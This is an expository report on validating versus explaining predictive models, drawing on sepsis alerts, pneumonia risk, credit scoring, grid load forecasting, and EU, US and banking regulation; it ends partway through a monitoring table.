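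| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold (0–100) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The thresholds strongly support local testing. Michigan misses 40% of sepsis cases at its threshold of 14, and would have missed more if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37. The table also shows why a hospital should not choose a model by its AUROC alone. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, where sepsis was more common.

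The new version did better than the old one at every site. The old model scored the same patients in the background, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 7% and 14%. This time, the results also supported Epic's own estimate for the new version, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. When the new version was tested against the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, and the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

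These figures leave out some of the patients a hospital would most want to catch. The model's early scores are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alert burden was also heavy, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

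The researchers also audited fairness by comparing the AUROC by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major differences beyond that. This is reassuring about how well the model ranks patients by risk, but it does not show that the alert catches sepsis equally often in every group. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a test on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where the two measures differed. The AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69, yet at the recommended threshold the alert caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older group. Only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis, so the 35% is uncertain, but an audit of the AUROC alone would have suggested that the alert worked worse for older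 patients, when it missed a larger share of cases among younger ones.

The Tufts researchers' main finding was that the model's measured performance depended on the unit of analysis. When they gave each patient a single score, the highest one, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as staff receive them, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Using one score per patient makes ranking look easier because it compares a sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset with other patients' highest score over their whole stay, which is often short. Muting the alert for eight hours after it fires, a common way to reduce the burden on staff, lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced the alert when it was needed. However, Tufts used the general version of the model, and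 retraining it on local patients might have improved these results.

The mix of patients also affects the result. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and reported an AUROC of 0.89 under the definition the hospitals had used to train the model, and 0.85 and 0.94 under two others. About two thirds of these patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. Much of the overall figure came from separating people well enough to go home from people who were not, which doctors can do without a model.

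Calibration was also poor. After rescaling, the scores differed from the observed risk by an average of 5 percentage points, while only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. The researchers concluded that the new version had largely overcome the old one's dependence on treatment. Their figures support this for antibiotic and blood culture orders, but the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they used only predictions from before the first lactate test.

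### Where to test, and how seldom it happens

Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023) argue in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* that a model should be validated on new data from the population it is meant to serve. Good results elsewhere may be luck, and bad results may only reflect a different population. Their example is a German score that predicts whether a patient's circulation will return after a cardiac arrest. Circulation returned in 43.8% of German cases but only 8.2% of cases in a group of Asian countries, so researchers there had to change the score's baseline to get sensible probabilities. A return rate close to Germany's did not reliably mean better calibration. The score was well calibrated in one European study where the rate was 28%, but less well calibrated for some patients in two others where the rates were close to Germany's.

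For a product that hundreds of hospitals use, this advice implies hundreds of validations. Tests at other hospitals still help a buyer judge how much performance varies and whether a local test is likely to be worth the effort, but they cannot determine the local threshold.

Published research on sepsis falls well short of this standard. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes in intensive care patients with sepsis:

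| What the study reported | Studies (of 75) |
|---|---|
| An explanation of the model | 64 |
| Calibration | 38 |
| An assessment of clinical usefulness | 37 |
| External validation | 27 |
| Prospective evaluation | 3 |

Researchers explained their models more than twice as often as they tested them on outside data, and about twenty times as often as they tested them prospectively, on patients who arrived after the model was finished. Most of the explanations ranked inputs by overall importance. Much of the gap probably exists because software produces a SHAP ranking in minutes, while a prospective study takes months.

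The existing external tests show why such testing is needed. One model for patients with sepsis and liver injury had an AUROC of 0.856 in internal validation, 0.880 on one outside database and 0.697 on another. The studies are also less independent than their number suggests, because 69 of the 75 used versions of the same public database, MIMIC. Mazza and colleagues rated 45 studies at high risk of bias, but found that the models usually ranked patients better than conventional severity scores, with a median AUROC advantage of 0.108. The models may well contain useful information that nobody has yet tested properly.

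### Limits of validation

Even careful validation provides little evidence about how a model handles rare events. Suppose a load model has made no severe error at 30 winter peaks. A model that fails at one peak in ten has about a 4% chance of getting through 30 without a failure, so the record rules out a failure rate much above 10% but not one of 5%. For a storm that comes once in ten years, an operator would need decades to test the model adequately.

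Banks observe many loan outcomes, but only after a long delay. If a bank introduces a model in January 2026 to predict default within a year, it cannot finish counting defaults among its 2026 borrowers until the end of 2027. It can look at payments missed in the first three months instead, but these are a proxy, and some borrowers who miss one will catch up. Even a large number of loans cannot replace data from different economic conditions, because defaults rise and fall together with the economy. A hundred thousand loans from one good year give a precise default rate for that year but almost no information about how the model would perform in a recession.

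Acting on a forecast can change the outcome that would have tested it. If a sepsis alert leads a nurse to start treatment early and the patient never develops organ failure, the alert will count as false. An alert can also help to make itself correct by prompting a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, since the usual research definition of sepsis requires those orders. The researchers at the four health systems acknowledged this risk but found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new model was introduced. Grid operators face a similar problem when a high forecast leads them to pay factories to use less power, since demand then falls short of the forecast.

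Hospitals can reduce the problem by running a model silently, as Tufts and Mass General Brigham did, with scores that no clinician sees. But a silent test can't show whether the alerts help patients, so a hospital also has to compare patients whose clinicians receive alerts with patients whose clinicians don't. MetroHealth reported that, in such a comparison in its emergency department, patients whose clinicians had access to an Epic sepsis alert received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. An alert with many false positives may therefore still help patients if staff can check it quickly, which the accuracy figures alone would not have shown.

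Validation results describe a past period, and distribution shift can make them obsolete, just as it can end a conformal guarantee. Continued monitoring can detect this, but how quickly depends on how often outcomes arrive. If a hospital has 100 sepsis cases a month and its model catches 60% of them on average, the monthly figure will vary between about 50% and 70% by chance. If the true rate falls to 50%, staff may need several months to be sure of it, whereas a grid operator whose load forecasts deteriorate as badly will usually know within days.

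## What regulators ask of explanation and validation

A bank or software maker that is satisfied with a model's record may still have to satisfy a regulator. Some rules require an explanation, some require evidence of accuracy, and some require both. Whether a supplier may substitute one for the other also matters, because explanations are much cheaper to produce than validation studies.

### American banks

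On 17 April 2026, three American bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the model guidance banks had followed since 2011. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

To assess conceptual soundness, a bank examines the model's design, assumptions and data, along with the tests its developers ran. When the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the guidance suggests that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what happened, for example by backtesting, and the guidance does not offer explanations as a substitute for it. For a model that predicts loan defaults, a SHAP ranking of the inputs is evidence of conceptual soundness, while a count of the borrowers who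 defaulted belongs to outcomes analysis.

If a model's design depends heavily on expert beliefs, the guidance recommends outcomes analysis as a way to evaluate those beliefs. It also recommends outcomes analysis for models bought from a supplier, who may withhold the code and data. A bank can compare a bought model's forecasts with actual defaults without seeing inside it, so evidence of accuracy may be easier to get than a faithful explanation.

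The guidance itself is not enforceable. Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It can therefore cover a bank's model for predicting loan defaults but not the language model that turns its attributions into sentences for a loan officer. The regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of both kinds of AI, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

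### Models that banks cannot explain well

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute in Basel, reviewed five countries' guidelines on models. Only a couple of the guidelines mentioned explainability by name. In the others it was implicit, for example in requirements that directors understand a model or that validators assess its design. One that did mention it was the OCC's 2021 handbook, which required a bank to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC withdrew the handbook in April 2026, so there is now less American guidance on explainability than when the paper appeared.

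Other authorities make understanding a model a condition of using it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates forbids banks to consider a supplier's model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Some capital rules require a model's results to be "plausible and intuitive". Two Dutch regulators have pointed out that AI may fail this requirement even when it estimates credit risk better than traditional models do.

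Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that explanations can be unfaithful, unstable, or plausible but misleading. They add that an explanation may not hold for a wider population, and that there is no accepted measure of whether one is correct or complete. They also note the irony that explainability matters most for the models that lack it, because under the guidelines complex models in important uses get the closest scrutiny.

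Their most significant proposal is to let good performance make up for a limited gap in explanation. A developer might first have to justify a complex model by showing how much it outperforms simpler ones in various scenarios. If its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", the regulator could waive part of the explainability standard. In return, the bank would accept safeguards such as frequent tests of whether outputs are stable, closer human oversight, and circuit breakers that automatically halt the model in extreme conditions.

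For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, they suggest allowing only certain uses or setting a stricter output floor. An output floor prevents the requirement calculated with a bank's own models from falling below a set percentage of what standard formulas require. If the formulas require $100 million for the whole bank and its models only $60 million, the current Basel floor of 72.5% would raise the requirement to $72.5 million. A stricter floor of 85% would raise it to $85 million.

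Under these proposals, strong performance can make up for a weak explanation, but not the reverse. This is the right priority if the aim is accurate forecasts, but the evidence of performance may be weaker than it looks. A complex default model tested only in good years could clearly outperform a simple one, then lose its advantage in a recession. Stability tests would not reveal this, because a model can be consistently wrong, though the floor would limit the damage.

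### Which forecasts the AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. A forecasting model is high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the product laws in Annex I. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 to products under Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

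| Forecast | High-risk? | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| A person's risk of default | Yes, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Sepsis risk, from software that needs outside assessment as a medical device | Yes, under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Electricity demand | Probably not | – |
| A bank's trading losses | Not on the list | – |

The entry for lending covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, so a model that predicts defaults by companies falls outside it. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, also notes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. For medical software, *High-risk AI systems*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the Medical Devices Regulation among the product laws. Software that predicts sepsis to guide treatment will usually need an outside assessment under that regulation. The Commission must specify by August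 2027 where product laws already give equal protection, and the AI Act's own requirements for those products may then be reduced.

Models already in use by these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that introduces a loan-default model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without meeting the requirements. It would also have a reason not to redesign the model, even if its borrowers had changed since the training data were collected.

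Electricity is the least certain case. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of electricity, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples inside and outside that category. The Commission excludes forecasts of energy demand because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances over intervals such as 15 minutes because it sees no direct link between the forecast and potential harm, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. Its high-risk examples include a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns, and one that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

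These fine distinctions may not last, because they follow draft guidelines that Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes are not strictly binding. The amended Act also counts a component as a safety component if its failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Someone harmed in a blackout after a load forecast was far too low could argue that the forecast meets this definition. The Commission's examples suggest that this argument would fail, because operators have reserves and other safeguards between the forecast and the harm.

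### Accuracy, explanation and oversight in the Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent to a degree, and meeting one requirement does not satisfy the other. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions along with the measure used. The article sets no figure for any sector. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks instead, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, describes the Act's broad scope as a central difficulty because it covers many techniques and very different uses.

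Developers have considerable freedom in choosing which accuracy measure to declare. The Tufts study of Epic's sepsis model found a much higher AUROC per patient than hour by hour, and a developer could truthfully declare either. The European Commission's *Article 13* limits this freedom somewhat, because it requires the instructions to state the accuracy users can expect and the known circumstances that may affect it.

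Article 13 is less demanding about explanations. A system must be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but the instructions must describe its ability to explain that output only "where applicable". The article does not require SHAP or any other explanation method. To interpret a 20% risk of default, a loan officer needs to know above all whether the model is well calibrated, which validation measures.

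The developer of a default model will generally assess its own compliance. According to the amendment, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves outside assessment bodies. An outside body does assess medical devices, and must check whether they meet the AI Act's requirements as part of that assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a system to enable its overseers to understand its limits, detect anomalies, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on its output) and interpret that output correctly. It mentions interpretation tools as an example of what can help with interpretation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the article's aim of reducing risks, in particular those that persist "despite the application of other requirements". Accuracy is one of those requirements,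 so a developer can't excuse an inaccurate model by pointing to an overseer who sees its explanations.

As worded, Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. Its weakness is that a developer could probably comply without measuring whether overseers catch more bad forecasts. The experiments with clinicians and fraud analysts give little reason to assume that overseers would catch more.

For fairness, the Act relies more on testing than on explanation. The instructions must report performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A bank without data on ethnic origin cannot compare errors between ethnic groups, and a new Article 4a helps with this. Developers of high-risk systems may process such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do and they protect the data and later delete them. The amendment extends this permission to the organisations that use the systems,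 but does not require them to check for bias.

### Reasons for a refused borrower

Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, the right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except infrastructure such as electricity. A patient whose sepsis alert never fired therefore usually cannot demand an explanation. A refused borrower can, but has no right under this article to see how accurate the model is.

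The site gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date because the amendment did not postpone Article 86. But the amendment did postpone the rule that classifies credit models as high-risk, so a bank could argue that the Article 86 right does not apply to these models before December 2027.

Data protection law already gives people a similar right when software makes the decision automatically. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, after an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit standing too weak. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It might be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, showing how far different personal data would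 have changed the result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The ruling in effect requires explanations to be faithful, since a plausible account of some other procedure would not describe the one actually applied. A faithful explanation can also help the customer spot a wrong input, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, but it doesn't show how often people with that score fail to pay.

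In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific main reasons for the refusal. Telling an applicant that their score was too low is not enough. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, so this rule requires faithfulness too.

The official commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose the reasons in different ways. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 40 points for payment history and 20 for income:

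| Compared with | Average for payment history | Average for income | Main reason for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 55 | 25 | Payment history (15 points short) |
| All applicants | 60 | 45 | Income (25 points short) |

Either notice would be acceptable. As with any attribution, the main reason stated in the notice depends on the baseline, and an applicant who reads only the notice will not know which baseline the lender used.

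Regulation B has a narrower validation requirement, which applies to lenders that want their scoring systems to use an applicant's age. Such a lender must first validate its system with accepted statistical methods, then revalidate it periodically. This requirement is separate from the duty to send accurate notices, and meeting one does not satisfy the other.

### Software whose basis a clinician can review

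American law on medical software comes closest to letting an explanation replace validation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, so its maker can sell it without first showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how well it performs. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software, and it must not analyse medical images.

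The FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly in its 2022 guidance. It recommended that makers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, which data they used to develop it, and the results of the clinical studies that validated it. On this reading, the basis for a recommendation includes evidence from outcomes, and a list of the inputs behind one patient's score does not provide that evidence. The FDA also gave software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device, partly because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. In January 2026, the agency revised the guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation, but the conditions in the Act remained.

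The exemption is based on the assumption that clinicians who can review the reasons for advice will notice when it is wrong. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as without them, which is evidence against this assumption, at least for diagnosis. This gives a hospital that buys exempt software more reason to test it on its own patients, since the FDA has not reviewed its accuracy.

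## What explanations add to validation

A test on past data shows how often a model was wrong under the conditions of the test. Knowing which inputs the model relies on can reveal that those conditions won't hold in use. Suppose a load model had an average error of 2% last year and relies heavily on one weather station. The station worked all year, so the test doesn't show how the model would perform if the station closed. Another model might achieve the same 2% only because its developer tested it with recorded temperatures, which aren't available when the forecast is made at 1 p.m. the day before. Antibiotic orders may have similarly inflated the measured accuracy of the first Epic sepsis model.

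A model can also rely on a signal specific to one site. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a network for detecting hip fractures that based its decisions on the type of scanner. Held-out images from the same hospital come from the same scanners, so they would not expose the problem.

A thorough tester could find all these faults without an explanation, by removing the station's readings, replacing recorded temperatures with forecasts, or trying the network at another hospital. But nobody can run every possible test. A model with 40 inputs has 780 pairs of inputs that could fail together. Information about which inputs the model relies on helps the tester decide which tests to run first.

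### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. On one set of patients, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project's researchers nevertheless judged the network too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

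The researchers had also trained a system that learns explicit rules, and one of its rules gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

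A test could not reveal the danger. Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, and 25% would die at home. A forecast of 5% is correct for the patients in the hospital's records, including those set aside for testing, because they all received intensive care. If the hospital uses the forecast to send such patients home, their risk of death rises to 25%. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model scores better on the test set if it learns such patterns. The model suits a health insurer that wants to predict outcomes under usual care, but it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

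The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern from the same data. They could have dealt with that, for example by retraining the network without the asthma input, but they rejected the network because it might contain similar patterns they didn't know about. For instance, if hospitals also treated pregnant women aggressively, the network might have rated these patients as safe to send home. The logistic regression had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

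Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 46 inputs for 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. They used a model of the form

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = β + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

where *p* is the probability of death and β sets the baseline risk. The model adds a score for each input and for ten pairs of inputs. A doctor can view each score as a graph or a heat map, and these pictures are the model itself. It is therefore an interpretable model, not a black box that somebody explained afterwards. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

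The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The rule-learning system had missed these two additional patterns. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the case, suggests that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest pain pattern without anyone noticing.

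Another graph showed that the recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients and that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the data used zero for any normal or unmeasured rate. If a hospital entered a real rate of 75, the model would receive a value it had never seen in training. A test set with the same coding would not reveal the problem.

The graphs did not show why asthma lowered the risk. Doctors worked that out from what they knew about intensive care. Caruana and colleagues could not explain some other details, such as a jump in risk at age 86, which might reflect how doctors treat very old patients or might be noise. They say answering such questions would take more data. The case is good evidence for examining what a model relies on, but only indirect evidence for post-hoc explanations, because it did not involve any.

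### Faults that nobody suspects

Asthma was a named input, and its effect surprised doctors. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether post-hoc explanations can reveal a fault that users have no reason to suspect. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, after adding a false clue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to only one class. They called a network faulty if adding the clue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

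When an image contained the tag, attributions for the faulty networks highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to a perfect explanation ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 across four methods, where 1 means identical. But the same methods highlighted the tag for normal networks that did not rely on it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. The methods did poorly at exposing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

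Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that attributions do not reveal the fault when the user sees only images without the clue. The evidence for this is weaker, because on hand X-rays without the clue, three of the four methods gave noticeably different explanations for faulty and normal networks, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown false clues, but a user with one suspect network has no normal version to compare it with.

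The most practical evidence comes from an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for the faulty classifier were:

| Explanation shown | Participants not warned of false clues | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
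| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations raised some doubt, but unwarned participants did not clearly reject the faulty classifier, whichever explanation they saw. Among warned participants, only the group shown the importance of named concepts clearly rejected it. That method measures how much a network relies on a concept the user chooses, such as stripes, so it can't reveal a concept nobody has thought of.

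Adebayo and colleagues studied only images and say it is unclear whether the results apply to time series. A load model with a dozen named inputs is probably easier to check than an image network, because a reviewer can consider whether each input belongs. A model that takes in hundreds of hourly values is more like an image network, since no single value means much by itself.

A tester can sometimes detect that a model relies on a false clue without knowing what the clue is. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out parts of chest X-rays from a collection of 93,203. For all five conditions, networks trained on full images did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. The networks were clearly using something other than the lungs, though some of this may be legitimate, because the signs of an enlarged heart, for example, lie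 partly outside the lungs. By contrast, networks trained and tested on eye photographs that lacked the region doctors use to diagnose glaucoma did little or no better than chance, as they should.

This test measures performance against known diagnoses, so it is a form of validation. The tester only has to know which part of the input ought to matter. A hospital could test a sepsis model in a similar way by hiding every vital sign and laboratory value and leaving only the times when staff ordered tests. If the model still ranked patients well, it would be relying largely on what clinicians already suspected.

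### Explanation or validation

Researchers disagree about whether hospitals and regulators should ask for explanations at all. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead. A clinician often can't judge whether the explanation of one patient's forecast makes sense, and so falls back on intuition. Ghassemi and colleagues object less to explanations of a model's general behaviour.

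In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) oppose making explanations a condition of approval. They argue that a post-hoc explanation may not give the actual reasons for a prediction, so it leaves doctors with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. Requiring explanations could also keep accurate models off the market because those models are hard to approximate. They would prefer regulators to require well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices. Doctors already prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials behind them, because they trust the regulator's review. Babic and colleagues make an exception for researchers who use explanations to generate hypotheses that they then test.

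In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) call the choice between explanation and validation a false dichotomy. They accept that explanations cannot replace trials, but argue that trials alone cannot prevent "loss of control". Trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients and can quickly become outdated. Clinicians who can see a model's reasons may notice failures that nobody foresaw, especially with health records, where an input such as blood glucose has a clear meaning. Explanations could also help developers discard implausible models before testing them on patients.

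The pneumonia case supports this last argument. A trial of the neural network might eventually have shown that patients with asthma were dying at home, but only after some had died. If few patients had asthma, the average result could have hidden those deaths. Reading a rule revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk. It is less clear how often explanations eliminate bad models in practice. A 2022 preprint of the same article stated that they already eliminate "the vast majority" before testing, while the 2025 version claims only that they may do so. The preprint also called explainability "our main tool" against loss of control, which the later version changes to "a useful tool".

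There is less disagreement about giving explanations to developers and auditors. *Clinical deployment environments* (2022) recommends explanations for troubleshooting and system checks, while acknowledging criticism that they cannot show whether a recommendation is correct. This is close to the exception that Babic and colleagues allow. The main disagreement is over whether clinicians should receive explanations of individual forecasts, and experiments with clinicians have so far provided little support for this.

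### Whether interpretable models solve the problem

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users won't know where. Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. With well-prepared data and meaningful inputs, simple and complex models often perform about equally well.

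Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. The team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, correcting problems in the data and trying again. Caruana and colleagues also found little difference between models when they used hospital data to predict readmission within 30 days. With almost 4,000 inputs, the interpretable model had an AUROC of 0.783, and the best black box they tested had 0.784.

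Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies best to surrogate models. An exact Shapley value is not a substitute for the model, and it can be entirely correct about what it measures. Babic and colleagues object that giving up deep learning could reduce accuracy too much in tasks such as reading medical images. They would still prefer an interpretable model for deciding who gets a scarce treatment such as dialysis, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients should be able to know the rules in advance.

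In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) doubts that very simple models are feasible in much of medicine and prefers deep networks with some interpretable parts. Grote also cites evidence that people struggle to spot errors even in quite simple models because there is too much information to take in. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, which is more than any doctor will read. A grid operator or bank can test an interpretable model and a black box on the same past cases to see which is more accurate.

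Rudin's remedy ensures that the explanation matches the model, but the model's forecasts can still be wrong. The logistic regression for pneumonia, for example, was easy to read but still contained the asthma error. Grote likewise points out that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new data.

Even an easy repair needs to be checked against outcomes. Suppose an average pneumonia patient has a 10% risk of death, and a doctor redraws the asthma graph so that asthma raises the risk. Adding 0.5 to the log odds gives an otherwise average patient with asthma a risk of about 15%, while adding 1 gives about 23%. The doctor cannot tell from the hospital's records which figure is right for patients treated at home, because most of the hospital's patients with asthma went to intensive care.

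### A procedure for a day-ahead load model

A grid operator can use attributions to find possible weaknesses in a load model, and use outcomes to decide which weaknesses matter. The five-step procedure below is a proposal, and evidence supports only some of its steps.

Before looking at any attributions, the operator's staff should list suspected weaknesses and note whether each input will be available at 1 p.m. and whether the developer tested the model with the version available then. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, participants clearly rejected the faulty classifier only when they knew what to look for. Staff then compute attributions for a year of forecasts and compare ordinary days, holidays, cold spells and the days with the largest errors. Odd shares deserve more attention than sensible ones because they are more informative. But a small share doesn't show that an input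 is safe, so the list should also include any input that is likely to fail. The pneumonia and New York cases support this kind of review for interpretable models, but the evidence for post-hoc attributions is weaker.

Next, the operator turns each suspicion into a test against metered demand. Suppose the model's usual error at the daily peak is 2.2%, and the tests give these invented results:

| Suspected weakness | Test on past days | Error at the peak |
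|---|---|---|
| The model depends on one weather station | Forecast last winter again without that station | 6.0% |
| The developer used recorded temperatures | Replace them with the weather forecasts issued at the time | 3.1% |
| The holiday input has almost no share between Christmas and New Year | Measure the error on those days over five years | 2.4% |

The station is a serious weakness, and the usual figure of 2.2% was too optimistic because real weather forecasts contain errors. The suspicion about holidays looks unfounded, although the test covers few days. When removing the station, the tester should fill the gap exactly as the control room's software would. This testing step has the best support because it is ordinary validation aimed at particular faults. An attribution cannot replace it, since inputs with small shares of the attribution can matter a great deal to accuracy, as weather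 and holidays did in the German load study.

The operator can use the test results to set limits on the system's use. *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) includes an audit procedure for medical AI in which the possible responses to a weakness are to add human oversight, restrict the system's use, or withdraw it. In an audit of a hip-fracture detector, for instance, one option was to exclude patients with deformed thigh bones if the deformities proved to cause errors. The procedure also recommends setting a "hard stop" in advance, a minimum performance level below which the hospital immediately stops using the system.

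A grid operator could switch to a backup model whenever an important weather station fails, and return to its previous model if the average error at peak load exceeds 5% for two weeks. Applying the 5% rule to past years would show how often it would have triggered needlessly. Hard stops like these are common for medical devices, but using them for load models is a proposal.

Once the model is in use, the operator monitors both its errors and its attributions. If the model and the baseline stay the same, an input's typical share can change only because the inputs have changed. Monitoring the shares is therefore a way of monitoring the inputs that gives more weight to those the model relies on. It cannot detect a change in demand that leaves the inputs as they were, which is why the operator needs the errors as well:

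| | Shares normal for the season | Shares unusual for the season |
|---|---|---|
| Errors normal | Continue | Check the inputs for faults or new conditions |
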